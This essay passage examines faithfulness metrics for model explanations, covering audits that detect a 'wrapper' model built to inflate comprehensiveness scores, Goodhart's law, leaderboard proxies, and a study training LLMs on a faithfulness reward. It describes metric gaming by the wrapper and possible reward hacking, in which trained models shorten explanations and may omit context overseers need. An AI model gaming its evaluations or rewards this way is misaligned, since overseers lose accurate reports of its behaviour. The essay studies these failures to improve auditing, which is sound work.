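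The warning is sensible, but accuracy on test data is a poor way to detect the problem. The neural network separated the classes as well as any of the models (an AUROC of 0.999), yet its removal score with LIME fell from 0.984 to 0.734 as the test replaced more features. The average confidence c and a plot of the score against the number of features replaced are more direct indicators.

Ralinirina and colleagues also suggest regularisation, training with restrictions that discourage overfitting. Their results are mixed. XGBoost's curve stayed almost flat, at 0.715 to 0.712 with SHAP. The neural network's AUROC fell to 0.888, and its LIME curve became less steep. The audit covered only 30 records, and a regularised model differs from the one a company uses.

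### Random explanations on the same model

A good score should separate a real explanation from a random one. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) call this ability diagnosticity and define it as the probability that a score is higher for the more faithful of two explanations. Measuring it exactly would require knowing which explanation is more faithful, but that is what the score is meant to measure. They therefore use pairs in which one explanation is very likely to be better. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes such pairs, each consisting of a method's explanation and a random one for the same input.

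An auditor can run the same comparison on the model under test and count how often the method's explanation scores higher than a random one. If it does so on most texts, the score at least depends on which words the explanation selects. A share near 50% means that either the method is no better than chance or the score doesn't distinguish better explanations from random ones. If random explanations also score high, the most likely reason is inflation, as with the wrapped FEVER model.

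A wrapper that recognises only one method's explanations could pass this check. To detect one, an auditor could replace a quarter, half and then three quarters of the highlighted tokens with random ones. With an ordinary model, the average score should decline gradually. A sudden drop after a small change would suggest such a wrapper, although a model that relies on one or two words could produce a similar drop.

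One can avoid random baselines by building a model whose reasons are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this by editing models, which also lets it test scores for written explanations. Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. It plants certain words in the training data as shortcuts to the label, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether attribution methods rank them near the top. Such tests are good evidence about a method or a score in general, but they can't show that a particular company's model has no wrapper.

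### A classifier that separates natural from ablated inputs

The wrapper depends on a case detector, so an auditor can train one in the same way and measure its accuracy on new texts. That accuracy is a rough minimum for what a wrapper could achieve.

Each text supplies three inputs, and a mistake on an ablated one lowers the sum of the two scores by at most 1. If mistakes on natural inputs are rare, a detector with accuracy a should therefore give a wrapped model a sum of at least about

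1 − 3 × (1 − a)

For attention on Movies, for example, c is 0.997, so a perfect detector would produce a comprehensiveness of 0.997 and a sufficiency of 0.003. The wrapped model got 0.89 and −0.09, a total of 0.20 below those values. The detector was right 93.3% of the time, so it made about 3 × 0.067 = 0.20 mistakes per text, enough to account for the whole shortfall.

(The confidences that Hsia and colleagues printed for this wrapped model, 1.00 on explanation-only inputs and 0.005 on explanation-removed ones, don't fit. Combined with the sufficiency of −0.09, the first would require a c of 1.09. The scores imply confidences nearer 0.91 and 0.11, and the detector's accuracy supports the scores.)

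The table gives the accuracy of all 20 detectors, followed by the printed sum of the two scores for the wrapped model.

| Dataset | Attention | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 93.3%, 0.80 | 91.2%, 0.74 | 93.7%, 0.82 | 85.0%, 0.77 |
| BoolQ | 91.8%, 0.75 | 99.3%, 0.98 | 99.8%, 1.00 | 92.2%, 0.77 |
| MultiRC | 82.6%, 0.50 | 81.7%, 0.48 | 90.9%, 0.73 | 82.3%, 0.47 |
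| FEVER | 93.1%, 0.54 | 91.6%, 0.51 | 90.7%, 0.85 | 91.5%, 0.75 |
| Evidence Inference | 78.6%, 0.54 | 77.5%, 0.51 | 88.9%, 0.79 | 78.6%, 0.50 |

Allowing for rounding, 18 of the 20 sums are at or above the minimum. The two exceptions are on FEVER, where the printed sum is 0.54 for attention (minimum 0.79) and 0.51 for Integrated Gradients (minimum 0.75). Both methods have the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on FEVER as on Evidence Inference, before and after the wrapper. Those scores are possible for Evidence Inference, where the minimums are 0.36 and 0.33, so someone probably copied them into the FEVER rows by mistake.

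The duplicate for random explanations probably belongs to BoolQ, where the minimum is 0.77, exactly the printed sum. The minimum on Movies is 0.55, which is 0.22 below that sum, while every other sum for these two datasets is within about 0.01 of its minimum.

These errors don't change the main conclusion. On Movies, the original scores for attention, Integrated Gradients and LIME pass the confidence check, and their wrapped scores are consistent with the detectors' accuracy. The paper reports confidences only for Movies, so on BoolQ only the wrapped scores can be checked, and they are consistent with the detectors' accuracy for all three methods. Leaving out the suspect row lowers the average gain in comprehensiveness on Movies from 0.59 to 0.57.

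For another model, the formula's result minus the reported sum is the room for inflation. The original Movies model had a sum of 0.07 with attention, so a wrapper could add at least 0.73. When accuracy is high, the score alone can't rule out inflation, but that doesn't mean anyone inflated it. At an accuracy of two thirds or less, the formula guarantees nothing. Low accuracy makes a wrapper less of a worry, but a developer could still have trained the model on the scores.

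The auditor should also count the detector's mistakes on natural inputs separately, because an ordinary accuracy test would expose a wrapper whose detector made many of them.

### Other replacement functions and other seeds

The choice of replacement function can determine which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on the same image classifier, replacing pixels with noise, a single value or a local average, among other options. Under the deletion score, the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They point out that someone could choose the replacement to favour a particular method.

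The ranking of features that scores best can depend on how the test changes them. This has been proved for a linear model, which only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose feature A has weight 2 and value 1, while feature B has weight 1 and value 5. Setting B to zero changes the output by 5 and setting A to zero changes it by only 2, so B should come first. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A should come first. Integrated Gradients is among the best possible methods for the first test, and the plain gradient is among the best for the second. Neither ranking is wrong, because one test measures the effect of setting a feature to zero and the other measures the effect of adding noise to it.

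A ranking that holds under several replacement functions is therefore better evidence than one from a single test, but a consistent ranking can still mislead. The insertion score ranked methods much more consistently than deletion did. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the fact that insertion starts from an image with all its content replaced. They measured how unusual each image was for the network by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, so a method's score depended mostly on how quickly it moved the image out of that abnormal region.

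Another quick test is to run the model on an input with everything replaced. The model should be about equally confident in every class, but in one set of experiments, the classifier still confidently predicted one class with most types of replacement. If a sentiment classifier labels a text of only mask tokens "positive", removing words from reviews will tend to lower its confidence in negative predictions and raise its confidence in positive ones, whichever words the explanation chose. Reporting the scores separately for each predicted class would reveal this.

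Picard and colleagues tested existing replacements and found none that both removed the information and kept the images reasonably normal. They propose a replacement image tailored to each model, which improves the trade-off. For now, an auditor has to use several replacement rules and see which results hold across them.

Changing the rule for removing words may also expose a wrapper. A detector trained on texts with deleted words might not recognise the same texts with mask tokens in their place, and the score would then fall sharply. Scores that haven't been inflated also change with the rule, so the auditor needs an independently trained model of the same design for comparison. The check works best if the model's owner doesn't know the new rule in advance.

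Retraining the model with different random seeds shows how much of a faithfulness score is due to chance. If several training runs make nearly the same predictions but get very different scores, the size of any one score means little. This variation doesn't prove that the reported score is wrong, because the runs may rely on different words. An auditor who can't retrain the model can at least vary the seeds for LIME's sampling and for the random explanations.

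### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, which express a prediction as a sum of contributions from the features. They don't present it as an agreed standard.

The first three items define the question by specifying the model and the exact output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the reference input. The next four describe the method, including how it treats missing features, which mathematical properties it has, and its sample sizes and random seeds. The last three concern evidence. Authors should report at least one sanity check, such as whether randomising the model's weights changes the explanations, along with one score for faithfulness and one for stability. They should also name the known failures that might apply.

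These items would answer several of the questions above. For example, stating the exact output settles whether the range from 0 to 1 applies. But the checklist doesn't require the three confidences, the scores of random explanations or a test of how easily a classifier recognises the ablated inputs. One of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples reports an insertion score of 0.74 for an image classifier. It describes the reference image for the attributions, but not the starting image for the insertion test or what a random ranking would have scored, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

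Authors could add the missing figures with little extra work. Any program that computes the two scores already outputs the three confidences, and random explanations need only a few more runs of the model. The classifier takes more work, but a small language model was enough for Hsia and colleagues.

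## What the result shows about proxy metrics

A faithfulness score is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about. Hsia and colleagues named their paper after Goodhart's law, a well-known warning about such metrics, and concluded that these scores shouldn't serve as benchmarks. That conclusion needs its own argument, because showing that someone can inflate the scores isn't enough to establish it.

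### Goodhart's law and its four types

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

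In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so picking the option with the highest proxy value partly selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the correlation held.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. Rewarding length would then make answers longer without making them better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial Goodhart as the case where adversaries try to game the proxy.

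The wrapper is adversarial in that someone changes the model to raise its score, but this describes the motive more than the mechanism, which is causal. In ordinary models, a large drop in confidence and a good explanation often occur together because both depend on which words the model relies on. The wrapper sets the drop directly, without changing which words the model relies on.

Accidental score inflation is closer to regressional Goodhart than to extremal Goodhart. A random search for the best-scoring words, for example, partly selects for odd responses by the model. Ablated inputs are very unusual, but a removal test uses them even when nobody is optimising anything, whereas in extremal Goodhart optimisation takes the system into unfamiliar conditions.

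The harm from optimizing a proxy metric can depend on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the goal G plus a random discrepancy, M = G + ξ. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If very large discrepancies are common enough (the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M, so raising M further tends to lower G.

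This mathematics doesn't carry over directly, because faithfulness scores have fixed limits and a wrapper's discrepancy isn't random, but the distinction between useless and harmful is still helpful. On the wrapped FEVER model, LIME and random tokens had the same comprehensiveness, so the score was useless for choosing between them. The score would be harmful if a customer rejected a model because training on ablated inputs had lowered its scores.

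### The argument against the scores as benchmarks

Hsia and colleagues' argument has two premises:

1. A metric works as a benchmark only if concerted efforts to optimise it lead to the improvement people want.
2. Simple methods can bring these faithfulness scores near their maximum without producing explanations that anyone would reasonably call more faithful.

They conclude that the scores are unfit to be benchmarks, and they apply this to EVAL-X as well as to sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

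For Hsia and colleagues, a benchmark can be useful without being a perfect measure. They accept that accuracy leaves out much of what people want from an image classifier, and they call ROUGE, which scores a machine-written summary by its overlap with human-written ones, a weak proxy for quality. Yet lowering the error on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision, and they credit efforts to raise ROUGE with transforming automatic summarisation. In their view, benchmarks exist to inspire such efforts, so optimising a metric within the rules isn't cheating, and if doing so produces nothing useful, the metric is at fault.

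Whether a benchmark can be gamed depends on its rules. A program that had memorised ImageNet's test labels would make no errors on it and would contribute nothing to computer vision, but organisers can prevent this by keeping the labels secret. Secrecy wouldn't stop the wrapper, because its detector recognises damaged texts it has never seen. Banning detectors wouldn't be enough either, because a developer can train the same responses into the model itself. Organisers could prevent both by making everyone use the same fixed model and submit only attribution methods.

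The second premise also needs care, because the existence of an easy way to get a high score doesn't show that researchers use it. Existing results are mixed. Computing Integrated Gradients more accurately raised both scores and was probably a real improvement, but training a classifier on random importance scores also raised comprehensiveness.

The argument is therefore strong against a leaderboard where people submit their own models. It is weaker against one that fixes the model, although the attacks on EVAL-X show that changing only the explanations can inflate some scores.

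Hsia and colleagues think the search for a better metric could still succeed. They compare it with the history of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published results can reveal about any one person. Researchers proposed and criticised many definitions of privacy before converging on that one. However, the comparison assumes that there is a single notion of faithfulness to converge on.

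### Honest use on a fixed model

Suppose a researcher uses comprehensiveness to choose between LIME and Integrated Gradients on a public model that nobody has tampered with. The wrapper experiment gives no direct reason to distrust the result. Most measurements fail if someone interferes with the thing being measured, and people still use them when they have good reason to think nobody has.

The experiment gives an indirect reason for caution. It shows that the score depends heavily on how the model responds to inputs that don't occur in ordinary use, and those responses can be odd even when nobody intended them to be.

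Defenders of the scores have two answers to this. Hase and colleagues propose training the model on ablated inputs so that its responses to them are meaningful. Edin and colleagues think even the unnormalised scores can be used to rank attribution methods within one model, because every method is scored using the same odd responses. Zheng and colleagues' test with noisy explanations also suggests that such rankings can work on text.

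In discussing Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, Hsia and colleagues write that such repairs fix a glaring flaw, but that "we still lack an affirmative argument for their usefulness". Removing one source of error doesn't show that the corrected score measures faithfulness.

One can make at least part of that argument for a model trained on ablated inputs. Its confidence on an incomplete text should reflect the remaining evidence, so comprehensiveness measures how much evidence for the predicted class is lost when the selected words are removed. This is meaningful, but it differs from faithfulness. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", the model may rely on both, yet removing either one might change its confidence very little. An explanation that selects only "superb" would then get a low score even though the model used that word.

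Researchers can still use faithfulness scores honestly if they claim no more than the test shows, for example that removing the words chosen by LIME lowers this model's confidence further than removing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients. That is useful evidence about the two methods, but it becomes less useful if people design attribution methods to win the comparison, because they can do so by exploiting the fixed model's odd responses.

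### Scores and human ratings on a leaderboard

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of decline on a real leaderboard in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. The HotpotQA leaderboard ranks question-answering systems that receive parts of ten Wikipedia articles and return an answer and, as the explanation, the sentences that support it. The ranking uses joint F1, which measures how closely the answer and the sentences match those that human annotators marked.

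Joint F1 therefore does not involve removing features, and Schuff and colleagues assume the explanations are faithful. They ask whether a proxy for an explanation's quality reflects what users think of the explanation.

The researchers tested ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Five crowdworkers rated each system, and each of the 75 workers saw only one system's output, on 25 questions from a pool of 100. For each question, workers rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. The researchers also recorded how long workers spent on each question.

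Joint F1 correlated moderately with the human ratings for understanding, but most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, and it grouped Joint F1 with other automatic scores and no human rating. Schuff and colleagues cite similar results from Clinciu and colleagues on written explanations, where the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at only 0.39 with human ratings, while two human ratings correlated at 0.82 with each other.

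Two of the artificial systems show how far the score could diverge from users' ratings. Both gave the correct answers. One showed only the sentences that the annotators had marked, usually two or three, and had a joint F1 of 1.00. The other showed every sentence it had received, about 41 per question, and had a joint F1 of 0.12. Users rated their usability at 83.3 and 85.8 out of 100, respectively. With five raters each, that small difference may be chance, but the much lower score didn't come with much lower usability.

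Schuff and colleagues recalculated the correlations between joint F1 and the human ratings for systems submitted within 12 months of each other, to see whether the score had become less meaningful with use. Over about three years of submissions, the correlations fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. Schuff and colleagues interpret this decline as an example of Goodhart's law.

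Goodhart's law may explain the decline in correlation, but the data don't establish it, because ten systems spread over three years leave only a few in each window. If the later systems also had similar scores, which seems likely as a leaderboard matures, the correlation would fall even if the score were as valid as before.

Schuff and colleagues recommend regularly checking automatic scores against human judgments. This is hard to do for faithfulness, because people can't see how a model reached its prediction. The nearest equivalent is to test a score on models whose decision process is already known.

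They also recommend reporting several scores without averaging them. Their proposed leaderboard sorts systems into groups, with a system in the top group unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. They expect this to discourage over-optimisation, since pushing one score too far would probably lower others.

The wrapper is a counterexample because it raised comprehensiveness while barely worsening sufficiency. With a perfect detector, it would belong to the top group. Using several scores helps only if they don't share a weakness. Even without such a trick, the top group can include poor systems. In Schuff and colleagues' ranking by human ratings, the top group contained a system that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences. Its usability rating was 20.8, but no other system was both as quick and as easy to judge.

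### Why there may be no single correct score

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness alone allows more than one score, even before considering an explanation's other desirable qualities. They describe each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the natural input, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses one altered input and measures the drop in the model's confidence, so there are no judgements to combine.

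A description of this kind has to meet four conditions:

1. The choice of altered inputs may depend on the natural input, the explanation and reference information fixed in advance, but not on further outputs of the model.
2. The judgement of each comparison uses the model only through its outputs on the natural and the altered input, and depends on at least one of them.
3. The final score depends only on the distribution of the judgements. If these are single numbers, improving one of them never lowers the score.
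4. The explanation affects the choice of altered inputs, the judgement, or both.

Eight existing measures fit this form, but tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, do not. The four conditions keep the three choices separate, but meeting them doesn't show that a measure is good. Comprehensiveness, for example, meets all four even when a wrapper has inflated its value.

The main formal result extends the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness to explanation infidelity, the measure based on predicted changes in the output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their toy model, removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. An attribution with exactly those values has a perfect infidelity score of zero. But its top two features have a sufficiency of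 −0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70, worse on both metrics than either features 2 and 3 or features 3 and 4. The toy model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because the requirement itself is incomplete, since the highlighting alone doesn't determine what a reader should infer from it. They don't attribute the disagreement to people meaning different things by faithfulness, or to measures of the same thing having different errors. On this view, no single score is correct, so an auditor should first decide what readers will use the explanation for, and then choose a measure that fits.

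Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant. It takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors in the score. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each regardless of the other factors.

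The method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the two interacting factors. A notice that can list only two reasons therefore includes late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone isn't always better. When two factors are each enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so this score would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule and want a lender to justify its choice by the purpose of the notice, which includes helping applicants find errors and improve their applications.

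Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness has a shared meaning, but their conditions partly build in that conclusion. The second condition admits only measures that score an explanation using the model's outputs, so comparing the eight measures could hardly have revealed a disagreement about whether outputs are the right standard. The researchers do mention a rival view, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it.

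That disagreement matters for the wrapped model, whose scores are correct only if one judges by its outputs. Choosing a measure to suit the purpose doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor can have good reasons for choosing comprehensiveness and still get an inflated score.

### Faithfulness as a training reward

Optimisation pressure on a proxy is strongest when a model is trained on it directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in this way. They studied the models' written explanations rather than feature attributions, but they looked for signs that the models had learned to exploit the reward.

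The reward works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word into the question, or add a hint such as a teacher's supposed opinion, and record the new answer.
3. Count the insertion as influential if the answer changed.
4. Have the model explain its new answer. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.

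In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

Half of the insertions in the data were influential, so a model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would be right only half the time. It would also score zero on the final measure, the correlation between influence and mention across the dataset. Under an older score for written explanations, a model could raise its score by mentioning everything.

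With inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For hints, Cheah and colleagues report 0.664 and 0.607. They report the same two values for a different task, in which the models learned only to predict whether a hint would change their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

They monitored two ways a model might exploit the reward. It might write less, to reduce the risk of mentioning something that had no influence, so they tracked the length of the explanations. It might also copy large parts of the question to make sure it mentioned the insertion, so they tracked the share of words in each explanation that also appeared in the question.

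Copying didn't increase significantly when the model correctly mentioned an influential insertion. But the explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues had said in advance that such a difference would be a sign of a shortcut. They call the behaviour "risk-averse" and acknowledge that it may leave out context that human overseers need, yet they conclude that the method avoids simple exploitation of the reward. Their evidence supports that conclusion for copying but not for length. Some shortening is legitimate, because an explanation should leave out a word that made no difference, but the reward doesn't measure what else the model left out.

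The source of the gain is also uncertain. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential insertions only once, using the model before training. They note that part of the gain could come from the model's answers drifting towards those labels during training, but they didn't measure the drift. As with the wrapper, the score could then rise because the model's behaviour had changed, without its explanations improving.

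Transfer between the two kinds of insertion is a more demanding test, because a model that had learned to report its reasons in general should do reasonably well on both. When Llama was trained on inserted words, it reached a correlation of only 0.178 on hints. Training it on hints didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. The models seem to have learned mainly when to mention the kind of insertion they were trained on.
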